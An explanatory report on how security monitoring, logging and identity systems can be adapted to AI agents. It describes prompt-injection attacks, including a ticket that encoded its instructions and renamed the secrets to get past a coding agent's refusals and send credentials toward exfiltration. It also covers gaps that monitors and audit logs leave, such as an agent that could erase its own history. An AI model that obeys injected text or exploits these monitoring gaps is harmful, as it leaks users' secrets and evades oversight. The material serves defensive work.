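# Adapting security monitoring and discovery tools to AI agents

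## How do security monitoring tools work, and what do they assume about people?

Security monitoring means collecting records of what happens on an organisation's computers and searching them for signs of intrusion or misuse. Some standard products gather logs or watch individual machines, others build a profile of each user, and others keep a list of what the organisation owns. Their telemetry (the records a system sends to its monitors) is largely about accounts, such as which account logged in, from where, and which files it opened. For most of the field's history, an account usually represented a person, and engineers designed the tools on that assumption.

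AI agents complicate security monitoring because they often act through the same accounts and programs that employees use. An agent is a program in which a language model completes a task by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. It may read a mailbox, query a database or edit code. The monitoring tools then receive records that look like an employee's, even though no employee chose the individual actions. How much of the existing monitoring still works for agents depends on how the tools work now and what their designers assumed.

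### What an agent does

A language model by itself only produces text. *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (Vinay, 2025) describes the loop that lets it act: the model reasons about the task, selects an action, calls a tool, observes the result, updates its plan and repeats. Each request to an outside function, such as reading a file or querying a database, is a tool call. One run of the agent, from the first instruction to the last action, is a session.

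Suppose a manager asks an agent why a customer's refund is late. The agent makes four tool calls: it searches the ticket system, reads the ticket, opens the payment record that the ticket mentions and drafts a reply. Nobody could have predicted from the manager's one-sentence request which payment record the agent would open.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for outside tools and data. Programs that offer tools through it are called MCP servers. Each server publishes a list of its functions and the inputs they accept, so a developer does not have to write a new connector for every pairing of agent and tool.

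The model takes in its instructions and the material it reads as text, and it does not reliably keep the two apart. If the refund ticket contains a line telling the agent to send other customers' payment records to an outside address, the agent may do it. Text like this, which the agent should only read but follows as an instruction, is called prompt injection. The attacker needs no password and installs no malicious software.

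### One stolen password, from log line to analyst

Security monitoring tools are easiest to understand through a case that doesn't involve AI. Marie works in the accounts department of a firm in Lyon and has reused her work password on a shopping site. Someone steals the site's customer list. At 03:10 one night, a stranger logs in to the firm's network as Marie from a country 9,000 kilometres away, where she has never been.

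For each login attempt, the login server writes a line to its log with the time, account name, network address and outcome. The firewall writes its own line about the same connection, in a different format and perhaps a different time zone, without the account name. A large firm produces so many of these lines that nobody reads them raw.

A SIEM (security information and event management) system gathers logs from many sources, puts them in one format and raises alerts based on rules. Collectors on the machines forward selected entries to a central system, which splits each entry into the same named fields (time, account, action, target, source address, result) and stores it for searching. Everything later depends on these consistent fields, because a rule can compare two logins only if the account name is in the same field in both. The system may also add context at this stage, such as the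 country the network address belongs to.

Correlation rules then link events that mean little separately. One common rule detects impossible travel by dividing the distance between consecutive logins on the same account by the time between them. Marie checked her mail from home at 23:40. To log in again at 03:10 from 9,000 kilometres away, she would have had to travel at about 2,600 kilometres an hour, so the rule raises an alert. Another common rule raises an alert after three failed logins from one machine within a minute. Both thresholds are based on rough estimates of what a person can do.

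The alert goes into a queue, and an analyst opens it. She looks for failed attempts before the login and checks what the account did afterwards. The login may be innocent, since a virtual private network can make an employee working at home appear to be on another continent. Often the quickest way to find out is to call the employee. Marie says she was asleep, so the analyst locks the account.

Other tools cover what the login record leaves out. EDR (endpoint detection and response) is software on a computer that records processes, files and connections and can stop them. If the stranger gets onto Marie's laptop and starts packing her folders into an archive, EDR records the process and the program that launched it, and can kill the process or cut the laptop off from the network.

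A more careful thief could avoid triggering the travel rule by logging in during office hours through a rented server in Lyon. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) tools are meant to catch him by raising an alert when an account or machine departs from its own past pattern. For example, Marie usually opens about 40 client files a day, but today her account has opened 4,000. Data loss prevention (DLP) tools inspect outgoing content and block uploads in which they recognise card numbers or a client list.

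Before any of this, a discovery tool finds and lists the devices, applications, accounts or agents in an organisation. Its failures are easy to miss. If Marie has a second laptop that nobody listed, probably nobody installed EDR software on it either, and its logs never reach the SIEM.

### Where the picture of a person came from

The idea that a theft will show up as a change in somebody's habits is older than all of these products. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) described how to get security warnings from audit trails, the running records of who used which files and programs. It divided misuse from inside a system into three kinds, from easiest to hardest to detect. A masquerader uses someone else's name and password. A legitimate user abuses their own access. A clandestine user takes control of the machine and works below the level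 at which it keeps records.

Marie's stranger is a masquerader. With the right password, the report observes, "he is a legitimate user as far as the computer system is concerned". What gives him away is that his use comes on top of hers, at odd hours, in unusual volume or on unfamiliar files. The method therefore needs a measure of "normal" for each user, and the report proposes some simple ones. For time of day, let Aᵢ be the user's past number of logins in hour i and Bᵢ the number today:

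score = Σ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)², summed over the 24 hours

Five sample users scored 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41, and the report would have singled out the users at 107 and 41 for a closer look. Nothing suggests that anyone had stolen their passwords; their hours were simply irregular. Now let Marie log in at the same two hours every day, and let a thief add three logins just after three in the morning. Her score is 3², or 9. A cutoff that spares the user at 11 would spare the thief as well. (The report itself calls the measure inelegant.)

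For quantities such as session length or records read, James P. Anderson Co. proposed reporting any value more than 2.58 standard deviations from the average. It described these values as the outer five per cent, but in a normal distribution they make up about one per cent. The company also acknowledged that monitoring can't detect use outside normal hours if a user normally works at all hours of every day.

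Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist, gave the idea its general form in "An Intrusion-Detection Model" (1987). In her model, subjects, normally users, act on objects such as files, programs and devices. Each audit record holds the subject, the action, the object, any error, the resources used and the time. The system compares the record with a profile of the subject's past behaviour, updates the profile and reports anomalies. The model did not depend on a particular make of computer or type of attack, and many later intrusion detection systems followed it. Denning allowed that a subject might be a process acting for a user, but in practice subjects were mostly people. A US government manual of the same decade, *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, treats a person and their account as the same thing. Under its guidance, an audit mechanism should be able to show every time "John"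 accessed the system and every time he accessed the nuclear reactor file.

Commercial products came later. TechTarget's *The history, evolution and current state of SIEM* traces them from firewalls, which filtered traffic without seeing its content, to the intrusion detection systems of the early 1990s, which compared network traffic with known attacks. These produced large numbers of false alarms and could not combine events from several systems. In 2005, the research firm Gartner coined the term SIEM for products that could combine them. Attackers then learned to work around fixed rules, and vendors went back to profiles. According to Veriato's *The Rise of User Behavior Analytics*, Gartner published a market guide in August 2014 to products that looked for anomalies in patterns of human behaviour. The word "entity" joined the name a year later, and IBM's *What is user and entity behavior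 analytics (UEBA)?* explains the addition as an extension from people to servers, routers and other connected devices. Varonis (2015), a vendor with a commercial interest in the claim, advertised Gartner's view that the new tools could catch abuse that SIEM and DLP often missed.

By 2018 the two lines had largely merged. Sadowski, Litan and colleagues (2018) reported in *Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics* that every SIEM vendor that Gartner ranked as a leader or visionary now offered some form of behaviour analytics. The products had also moved from plain alarms towards risk scores, usually from 0 to 100, which combine how unusual an event is with how likely it is to indicate an attack. The statistics had improved a good deal since 1980, but the products still relied on the same reasoning, that an intruder will disturb an established pattern.

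### Five assumptions

These designs rest on five assumptions. Most were reasonable in 1980, and for human staff they still mostly are.

1. One account means one responsible person. The analyst who telephones Marie relies on this. An agent that works under Marie's login leaves her name in the log, and she may have no idea what it did.

2. People have habits and limited speed. James P. Anderson Co. expected individual users to settle into patterns that a masquerader would disturb. The rules on travel and failed logins add a physical limit.

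3. A permitted action is usually an intended one. The 1980 report started from the premise that most use of a system is benign and proper, and it conceded that small abuses by authorised users would escape any statistical test. Its example was an employee who prints Snoopy calendars. When a firm lets Marie export the client list, it trusts her to do so only when her work calls for it. Prompt injection can produce the same export with nobody at the firm having wanted it.

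4. Assets last long enough to be listed. The surveillance system of 1980 was to run once a day. Its prototype applied no statistical test to a user without a history, and it dropped any record that had been idle for fifteen days. Sadowski and colleagues told buyers to allow at least 30 days for a trial, partly so that the product could learn what was normal. An agent that starts, works for eleven minutes and disappears does not fit either timetable.

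5. The recorded action is enough to judge the act. Early audit trails were a by-product of billing, and James P. Anderson Co. complained that accounting needs had decided what went into them. Security logs are richer now, but a typical entry still gives an account, an action, an object and a time. The analyst supplies the reason, from her knowledge of the job or by asking.

Even before AI agents, monitoring tools could not always link an account to one person or rely on human habits to judge its activity. Every large organisation has service accounts, which software uses for tasks such as running a nightly backup or connecting a website to its database. They are one kind of non-human identity, the general name for an account, key or token used by software instead of a person. Several engineers may know the password to the same service account. At three in the morning, the account may read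 every file the organisation has, at machine speed, with no person to contact about it. Sadowski and colleagues found that vendors specialising in malicious insiders did not monitor service accounts, although other UEBA vendors did. They also noted that attackers often hide behind these accounts.

Gartner's analysts also thought profiling was insufficiently proven for some people, including administrators. Administrators and developers can behave so irregularly that a baseline is hard to build, and anyone who misbehaves from the first day of profiling will look normal afterwards. Irregular behaviour weakens a popular example of what UEBA is for. In TechTarget's version, a thief with an administrator's password could get into sensitive systems but would find it almost impossible to mirror the administrator's actions. That is probably true if the administrator has a steady routine, but much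 less so if they spend the week handling emergencies.

Security teams could still monitor scripts, because a script's steps are written in advance. For example, an engineer writes a backup job and a colleague can read it. The team can then allow the job's account to connect from one server between two and four in the morning and treat anything else as suspicious. An agent's behavior is much harder to predict, because its next step depends on text it has just read.

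Attackers have long exploited ordinary programs through their input too, for example by slipping database commands into web forms. But the programmer never meant the form to carry commands, and she can close the flaw once she finds it. An agent, by contrast, is useful because it acts on what it reads. The refund agent needs to open the payment record that the ticket mentions, and the same ability leads it to follow the planted line about other customers' records.

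An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Vinay describes errors that cascade through a session when a wrong early guess leads to a poor query and the query's output reinforces the guess. MCP's fixed formats help only in part, since they constrain the form of a call but don't ensure that it is the right call to make. If the refund agent went wrong in this way, a conventional log might show a series of valid requests from an authorised account but not the sentence in the ticket that triggered them.

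## What do existing tools record when an agent acts, and what is missing?

The refund agent is invented, but researchers have staged the same failure with a commercial product. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, published in August 2025, describes an attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Developers often use an MCP server to connect Cursor to Jira, their team's ticketing system, so they can ask the agent to summarise a ticket or help with the fault it describes. Many companies automatically turn customer support emails into Jira tickets, so a stranger can write text that the agent will later read.

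The researcher put dummy credentials for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, in the file where developers usually keep real ones. Citing security concerns, Cursor rejected several tickets that tried to get them. It accepted one that didn't mention credentials. That ticket presented the job as troubleshooting, encoded its instructions and called the two secret strings "waffles". Cursor searched the researcher's folders, found the strings and prepared a web request with both in the address. A setting meant to protect files outside the project was on but did not stop the search.

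Nothing left the machine automatically, because the researcher had turned off auto-run, the mode in which Cursor acts without asking for approval. Zenity Labs says auto-run is common because approving every tool call is exhausting. Cursor's team replied that the problem was known and advised users to connect only to servers with trusted content, which is hard to do when the server is the company's own ticket system.

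*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uber emulated the attack under controlled conditions, from the email to the outgoing request. Newer models may well refuse the waffle ticket, but the route is still open. Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes a similar 2026 test that used a fake bug report. Tenet, the firm that ran the test, says AI assistants at more than 100 organisations executed its test code.

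In this example, auto-run is on and a developer asks her assistant to summarise a ticket. The assistant reads the ticket, opens her credentials file, sends the contents to the attacker's website and gives her the summary.

### What the standard tools record

A firm with a full set of standard tools would have roughly the following records of this theft. (A web proxy is a relay through which employees' web traffic passes.)

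| Tool | What it records | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| EDR | The editor's process, any commands it started and its network connections; on detailed settings, the opening of the credentials file | The developer's request and the text of the ticket |
| Sign-in logs | The developer's login that morning, and perhaps the approval that connected her editor to Jira | Any entry for the theft itself, because opening a local file requires no login |
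| Web proxy | A connection from her laptop to an unfamiliar domain; the full address, with the credentials in it, only if the proxy decrypts traffic | The reason for the request |
| DLP | An alert, if the tool inspects web addresses and recognises the format of an AWS key | The whole event, if the agent encodes the key before sending it |
| SIEM | Whatever the other four forward, joined by account, laptop and time | Any event for the ticket's text reaching the agent |

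A SIEM rule could use these records to raise an alert when a program opens the credentials file and the same laptop then contacts a domain that nobody in the firm has visited before. But both events are common in innocent work, because developers' programs open that file whenever they deploy to AWS, and developers visit unfamiliar websites all day. An analyst who got the alert would phone the developer, as she phoned Marie, and the developer would truthfully say that she had asked for a summary of a ticket.

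Vendors sometimes overstate the gap. In SecurityInfoWatch's *7 Blind Spots AI Agents Create for Security Teams*, Brad LaPorte, chief marketing officer of the security vendor Morphisec, argues that encrypted AI traffic is effectively invisible to network tools. But many firms decrypt employees' web traffic at the proxy and could in principle read the assistant's exchanges with its model. LaPorte is more convincing on EDR, which can miss an agent because it works inside a legitimate program and does things that look normal for that program.

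None of the five tools records the connection between the ticket and the file. Jira's server can record that the developer's account read the ticket, and EDR can record that her editor opened the credentials file. Between those two events, a tool call returned the ticket's text to the assistant, and the text entered the model's context, which is the text the model works from at each step. The model then produced the next call. That step creates no process, login or file of its own for a conventional tool to log. An investigator could match the two events by time and read the ticket, but she would have to suspect the ticket first, and the assistant may have read thirty other documents that morning.

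*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a semantic gap in existing tools. Some record what an agent intends to do and others record what it does to the computer, but neither kind connects the two.

### What a useful record contains

Most of the missing data already exists, because the agent program needs it to run. The simplest example is the developer's prompt. An analyst who can see that the developer asked the agent to summarise a ticket will find it suspicious that the agent opened the credentials file, because the task doesn't require AWS keys.

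She also needs the tool calls with their arguments and results. The result of the first call contains the whole ticket, including the hidden instructions. The arguments of the later calls contain the path of the credentials file and the attacker's web address. A log with only the tool names would list a ticket lookup, a file read and a web request, which could all be part of a developer's normal work.

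A list of the tools available to an agent shows what it could have done. Li and colleagues also collect the configuration of the MCP servers and the software packages installed on the machine. This helps in judging what a call actually did, because a tool's publisher chooses its name and description, and the name may be misleading.

To link these pieces, each session and each tool call needs an identifier, and each result needs to repeat the identifier of its call. A developer may have three sessions open at once on one laptop, and without identifiers the analyst would again have to guess from timestamps which records belong together.

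Many agents also produce stated reasoning, text in which the model explains its plan. In one of Zenity's failed attempts, the model wrote in its reasoning that the assistant should not search for and expose sensitive data, which would have shown an analyst that the ticket contained a request to do so. But the model generates this reasoning like any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches what determined the action. After the successful ticket, the reasoning would probably have described a search for a debugging string. The arguments and results of tool calls are better evidence because they record what passed between the agent and its tools, regardless of the model's explanation.

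### Six places to collect it

Organisations can collect this data at several points between the user and the operating system. None of them covers everything.

| Collection point | Covers | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local caches (history files that agent programs keep) | Whole sessions of supported programs | Other programs, most cloud agents, and history deleted before collection | Little computing time; repairs when vendors change their formats |
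| Hooks | Steps that the vendor exposes, before they take effect | Steps and programs without hooks | A short wait at each step; setup on every machine |
| Gateways | Traffic from many machines in one place | Local actions, and traffic that goes round the gateway | Changes to agent programs; a relay that has to stay up |
| Instrumentation in the agent's code | Model calls and tool calls in order | What a command does after the agent launches it | Developers' time, again whenever the framework changes |
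| Kernel-level tracing | Processes, files, connections and decrypted model traffic on one machine | Actions on remote servers | A small slowdown; administrator rights; specialist upkeep |
| Provider's audit logs | Agents that run in the provider's cloud | Local actions, and anything the provider omits | Licences; reliance on the provider's accuracy |

The widely used coding agents Cursor, Cline and Claude Code keep their session history in small databases or text files on the developer's machine. Uber's ADR (Agentic AI Detection and Response) Sensor reads those files and matches up the scattered entries to rebuild each session in order, from the prompt through the reasoning and tool calls to the outcome. It adds the machine's MCP configuration and a list of installed Python and JavaScript packages, then forwards everything to central systems, where a separate detector analyses the sessions.

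The sensor runs once an hour and takes 0.182 seconds on average, or less than five seconds a day. Li and colleagues report that the whole system has run at Uber for over ten months, has reached more than 7,200 company MacBooks and processes over 10,000 sessions a day. The figures come from the team that built the system, but they are fairly strong evidence that a large company can collect full agent transcripts from ordinary laptops with almost no slowdown.

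The sensor's most serious limit is delay. It may register an action up to an hour late, or half an hour late on average if actions are spread evenly across the hour, while the ticket theft would be over in a minute or two. Li and colleagues acknowledge that credentials had often left the company by the time detections surfaced. In response, Uber added a hook that blocks prompts containing recognisable secrets.

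The sensor also depends on files that Uber does not control. Vendors can change the file format in any update. An agent that runs commands with the developer's permissions could probably edit or delete its own history before the next collection, and an attacker who hijacked the agent would have good reason to make it do so. An agent running in a provider's cloud may leave no local history. If developers start using a fourth coding agent, the sensor will miss it until someone writes a parser for it.

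Li and colleagues considered using a gateway instead, but objected that gateways require changes to the agent programs, do not work with streaming responses (answers that arrive piece by piece) and capture only part of the context. The objection about streaming seems too strong. AgentSight reassembles streamed answers, so recording them is possible, although a gateway that blocks content has to hold text back until it has checked it. How much context a gateway gets depends on where it sits. One in front of the model receives the conversation so far with each request, including the ticket. One in front of the MCP servers would receive the request for the ticket but not the prompt that led to it, and would miss the theft of the credentials if the editor has its own function for reading files. Li and colleagues suggest that agent programs could attach a statement of intent to each tool call,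 which would help, although the statement would again be the agent's own account.

Cursor and Claude Code added hooks in late 2025. At fixed points, such as just before sending a prompt, the program runs an outside script, passes it a structured description of the step and waits for an answer. The script can record, change or stop the step. A hook on file access could act before the assistant opened the credentials file, if the vendor offers a hook at that point. Microsoft Defender uses hooks for local coding agents and inspects network traffic for agents without hooks (Scalzi, 2026, *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*).

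Firms that build their own agents can add code to them that clearly records each model call and tool call. But Zheng and colleagues point out that this code needs constant updates and that an agent can escape it with a single shell command. If the agent writes a short script that reads the credentials and sends them out, the log may show only one successful tool call named "execute script". The developer of the recording code also has to assume that the agent cooperates.

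### Tracing from underneath

AgentSight does not rely on the agent program's cooperation. It uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One group of probes attaches to the functions that encryption libraries use to send and receive data, and copies the agent's exchanges with its model in readable form. Another group records new processes, opened files and network connections. It also records files opened by scripts that the agent launches, because every program has to go through the kernel to open a file.

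AgentSight then joins the two streams using three signals. It tracks which process started which, so it can attribute a script's actions to the agent that launched it. It looks for actions within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the model responds. It also compares details in the response, such as filenames and web addresses, with the arguments of the system calls that follow. In the ticket case, the model's response would name the credentials file and the editor or one of its child processes would open that file a moment later, so most analysts would connect the two.

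Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on a similar attack. They told a coding agent to download and build a program whose documentation led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, merged them into 37 and passed them to a second language model, which rated the activity an attack with high confidence. A single staged success doesn't show how many attacks the method would miss or how many harmless sessions it would flag.

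The speed tests were also small. Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on three tasks, each three times with tracing and three times without. Tracing slowed compiling a set of programs by 0.4%, exploring a code repository by 3.4% and writing code by 4.9%, an average of 2.9%. They used a Linux server. macOS does not offer eBPF, so a company that uses MacBooks, as Uber does, would need another way to trace agents. Tracing on a laptop also can't follow a request once it reaches a remote MCP server.

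### When the provider's log is wrong

For an agent that runs entirely in a provider's cloud, the provider's audit log may be the customer's only record, and it can be incomplete. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes used a file to answer a question without this appearing in the audit log.

Accounts of the fault differ slightly. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* describes users reaching files without appearing in the log. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a narrower fault, in which the log recorded the interaction but could omit the file's name. Either way, an investigator who searches the log for everyone who opened a particular file would miss the access.

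According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft reportedly rated the fault "important", fixed it on 17 August 2025 and chose not to notify customers. Many customers would then have learned only from Korman's article that their older logs might be incomplete. The fix closed this hole, but customers can't inspect the provider's logging code for others. They can periodically test for gaps by asking the assistant about a known file and checking whether the file appears in the log.

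### Which input caused the action?

Even a complete transcript doesn't show which of the many things the assistant read made it open the credentials file. Security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents. Provenance systems record which processes read and wrote which files, so an investigator who finds a malicious file can trace it back to its source. This works well for a program that reads one file, writes another and stops.

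A web browser may stay open for a week, load 500 pages and save 20 files. The operating system doesn't record how data moves inside the browser, so the provenance system links each file to every page loaded before it was saved, since any of them could be the source. An investigator who follows these links back through a few such programs ends up with most of the machine's activity, a problem researchers call dependency explosion. One remedy is to divide the long-running process into smaller units, such as a browser tab or a single server request, and assume that an output depends only on inputs in its own unit.

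An agent's context is harder to divide. At each step the program normally sends the model the conversation so far, so the twentieth tool call may depend on the user's prompt, the agent's standing instructions or any of the nineteen earlier results. If a session has n tool calls, the number of possible links from an earlier result to a later call is

n(n − 1) / 2

Li and colleagues assembled 302 test tasks, which average 28.5 tool calls each. A session with 28 calls has 378 possible links between calls, and only a few may matter. Some agent programs also replace older material with a summary to save space, which blends several sources into one. Starting a fresh session for every ticket would help, but people use agents partly because one session can draw on many sources.

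The sensor records the sequence of events, but an earlier result did not necessarily cause a later tool call. Li and colleagues therefore slightly overstate what the sensor does when they say it records a full causal chain.

AgentSight connects the model's response to the file that the computer then opened, but it relies on the second language model's interpretation of the trace to connect the response to the ticket. Simple text matching would not have linked Zenity's ticket to the credentials file, because the ticket was encoded and, even when decoded, gave only the first letters of the folder and file names. The decoded text did include the attacker's full web address, so a tool that decoded the ticket could link it to the final request.

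Guidance from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends session tainting, in which the monitor puts a warning label on all of the agent's later steps once doubtful material has entered the session. In its example, an investigator traces an instruction to delete a database table to a skill (a packaged set of instructions) that the agent loaded from a ticket three steps earlier. Tainting is easy to automate because the monitor doesn't have to work out what caused each step. For the same reason, it marks too much, and an assistant that reads outside tickets all day would have very few untainted sessions.

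An investigator could also rerun the session in an isolated environment without the ticket and see whether the assistant still opens the file. Language models may respond differently to the same input, so she would need several runs with the ticket and several without it. She would also need the original prompt, the standing instructions, the tool definitions, every earlier result and the exact model, and few logs keep all of these.

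### Two unfinished formats

A SIEM can use agent records only if they arrive in consistent fields, and two open projects are trying to define those fields. Developers use the older one, OpenTelemetry, to monitor how their software performs. Its basic unit is the span, which records one timed operation and links to the operation that started it. In the ticket case, one long span would cover the assistant's run, and shorter spans inside it would cover each model request and tool call.

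OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets the names and contents of these records. It requires the type of operation and the model's provider. It also calls for the agent's name and version and a conversation identifier when the program has them. The standing instructions, the list of available tools, and the messages, which hold the prompt and the arguments and results of tool calls, are optional, and someone has to switch them on. A program could therefore follow the conventions without recording the ticket's text.

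OpenTelemetry leaves out messages by default because they are likely to contain personal data, and it advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. These defaults suit a developer who wants to know why an agent is slow, but an investigator needs nearly everything they leave out.

The field names are also still changing. OpenTelemetry marks the conventions as "Development", its label for unfinished work. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.39 added conventions for MCP. Programs built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep sending the old names until someone opts in to the new ones. A firm with several agents may therefore receive both, and a SIEM rule that matches only one name will silently skip records that use the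 other. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives events from different products the same fields so that analysts can search them together. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added a set of fields for AI operations. Products can attach these fields to existing kinds of event, such as a call to an outside service or the start of a process.

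The new fields leave out most of the information needed in the ticket case. lmodel's *Class*, an unofficial rendering of a later draft of the schema, lists the fields that describe an exchange. They record a session identifier, the programs at either end, the AI's role (retrieving information, for example, or executing a tool) and counts of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. There is no field for the prompt, the arguments of a tool call or the stated reasoning.

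OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, has proposed an extension. The following shortened record uses the layout in OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF*, with invented values for the moment when the assistant opens the credentials file:

```json
{
  "class_name": "API Activity",
  "activity_name": "Agent Tool Use",
  "time": 1790000000000,
  "actor": { "user": { "name": "CodingAssistant", "type": "AI Agent" } },
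  "api": { "operation": "tools/call" },
  "unmapped": {
    "aos": {
      "tool_call": {
        "name": "read_file",
        "arguments": { "path": "~/.aws/credentials" }
      },
      "context": { "session": { "id": "s-0412" } },
      "step": { "reasoning": "Looking for the string in the ticket" }
    }
  }
}
```

Data goes under "unmapped" when the common schema has no agreed field for it, as with the path, the session and the reasoning here. A SIEM can store this data, but a ready-made rule about credentials files won't check there. OWASP's own examples also put the same data in different places. One puts the arguments directly under the tool call and the session identifier under the context. The next puts the arguments in a list of inputs and the session identifier under the actor, so a rule written for the first record would fail on the second. Neither example names the person the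 agent was working for.

AWS reports that the OCSF and OpenTelemetry maintainers have begun working together to combine security and performance data. For now, a firm that wants to search prompts and arguments across several kinds of agent has to write much of the translation between their data formats itself.

### Secrets, privacy and storage

A store of agent transcripts is worth stealing because it contains passwords that developers paste into prompts and customer data from files that agents read. At Uber, Li and colleagues found hundreds of credentials, of 26 kinds, that employees had inadvertently shared outside the company through their agents. If Uber had stored those sessions unredacted, its security team would have been holding a collection of working credentials.

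Uber automatically scans the telemetry and removes secrets where it can. It also encrypts the data in transit and allows only security staff to access it. Before deployment, it put the system through legal, privacy and risk review. Automatic scanning works best on secrets with a fixed format, such as AWS keys. It is more likely to miss a password that someone made up, which can look like any other word, or a customer's medical complaint, which has no fixed format.

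Removing secrets from the log can also destroy evidence. After the ticket theft, the firm needs to know which key to cancel. It could log a fingerprint of each secret instead of the secret itself. The fingerprint is a code computed from the secret using a different key, which the firm holds separately. The firm could then identify the stolen key by comparing the logged fingerprint with those of its own credentials.

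The developer also has an interest in limiting who can read these records. Her login record shows roughly when she was at work. Her prompts show what she didn't understand, how she went about a task and perhaps what she thinks of a colleague. Even if no outsider ever breaks in, a manager could use the transcripts to judge her performance.

Uber keeps the telemetry for 13 months, which at 10,000 sessions a day amounts to about 4 million sessions. Li and colleagues don't give a storage cost, but it depends largely on how much text the log stores. As a rough calculation, suppose that a session has 28 tool calls and that each returns 5 kilobytes of text. If the log stores each result once, a session takes up 140 kilobytes, and 13 months of sessions take up about 0.55 terabytes.

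OpenTelemetry's optional field for input messages holds the chat history that the program sent to the model. The program typically sends that history again at each step, so a log that keeps the field for every model call stores the early results over and over:

5 × (1 + 2 + … + 28) = 2,030 kilobytes per session

Over 13 months this comes to about 8 terabytes, more than 14 times as much for the same information. Ordinary storage can hold that easily, but many SIEM products charge by the volume of data they take in. One file from a large codebase can also exceed 5 kilobytes. The repeated history grows with roughly the square of the session's length, so the longest sessions, which are often the hardest to reconstruct, cost the most to keep. Storing each message once and referring to it by its identifier avoids the repetition.

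A firm could save more by keeping full text for a few weeks and only identifiers, tool names and arguments for the rest of the year. This would also put less private material at risk. If someone discovered the ticket theft after six months, the investigator would still find the path of the credentials file and the attacker's address. To recover the instructions that led to the theft, she would need the original Jira ticket, which someone might have deleted by then.

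## When an agent acts, whose name is in the log?

A transcript can show what an agent did, but an investigation often starts from another system's log. If payment records have leaked, the first evidence is usually an entry in the payment database's log showing that an account ran a query at a certain time. To find the right transcript among thousands, the investigator has to work out who or what was using that account.

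In the refund example, a manager (call him Paul) asks an agent why a customer's refund is late, and the agent looks up payment 8841. The firm could have given the agent access to the database in four ways. Each leaves a different log line for the same query:

```
1. Paul's own session
   14:02:11  user=paul                      SELECT * FROM payments WHERE id=8841
2. Shared service account
   14:02:11  user=svc-support               SELECT * FROM payments WHERE id=8841
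3. Delegated token
   14:02:11  user=paul  actor=refund-agent  SELECT * FROM payments WHERE id=8841
4. The agent's own identity
   14:02:11  user=refund-agent              SELECT * FROM payments WHERE id=8841
```

In the first arrangement, the agent works inside a session that Paul has already opened, for example in his browser. The log line is the same as if he had typed the query himself. In the second, the agent's developer gave it the key to a service account that a reporting script and two other agents may also use. In the third, the agent presents a short-lived credential, called a token, that names both Paul and the agent. In the fourth, the agent has its own entry in the company directory, as an employee would.

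| Arrangement | Which person? | Which agent? | Which session? | On whose instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's own session | Paul, but perhaps only in name | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently Paul's |
| Shared service account | Unknown | Unknown if several programs share the key | Unknown | Unknown |
| Delegated token | Paul | refund-agent | Only with an added identifier | Paul authorised the agent, but perhaps not this query |
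| Agent's own identity | At best an owner listed in the directory | refund-agent | Only with an added identifier | Unknown |

The delegated token shows that Paul let the agent act for him, perhaps by clicking "Allow" three weeks ago, but not that he wanted payment 8841. An agent that runs by itself every night isn't acting for a particular user, so its own identity is the most accurate name available for the log.

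An investigator can fill some of the gaps by matching the query's time to the agent program's own records, but if thirty managers are using the agent at once, several of their questions may match that time.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, says that systems often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it. The paper recommends delegated tokens to fix this.

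### Impersonation and delegation

Delegated tokens build on OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask users whether one application may access another. When the user agrees, an authorization server issues the application an access token, so the application never needs the user's password.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways for a program to act for a person. Under impersonation, the program receives a token that names only the person, so a service that accepts the token can't tell the program from the person. The standard describes this as "A is B within the context of the rights authorized by the token", where A is the program and B is the person. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity and the token names both.

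To get a delegated token, the agent sends the authorization server two credentials. The subject token represents Paul and the actor token represents the agent. The server checks both and can then issue a new token like this one (the names are invented):

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "exp": 1790000600,
  "scope": "payments:read",
  "sub": "paul@example.com",
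  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" }
}
```

The "sub" (subject) field at the top names the person whose rights the agent is using, and the "act" (actor) field names the agent. The other fields give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, its expiry time and what it permits. Without the "act" field, this would be an impersonation token.

RFC 8693 makes the actor token optional. If the agent sends only the subject token, delegation is impossible. Even if it sends both, the authorization server decides whether to put both names in the token it issues. A firm can therefore comply with the standard and still have only Paul's name in its database log. The authorization server may have its own record of which program requested the token, but the investigator would have to know to look there.

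The "act" field also doesn't show what kind of actor it names. In the standard's first example, it contains `admin@example.com`, which looks like a human administrator's address. The draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to classify actors or to represent them across different kinds of token. Until they do, a SIEM rule meant only for AI agents needs a separate list of agents' actor names.

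### When the agent brings in a sub-agent

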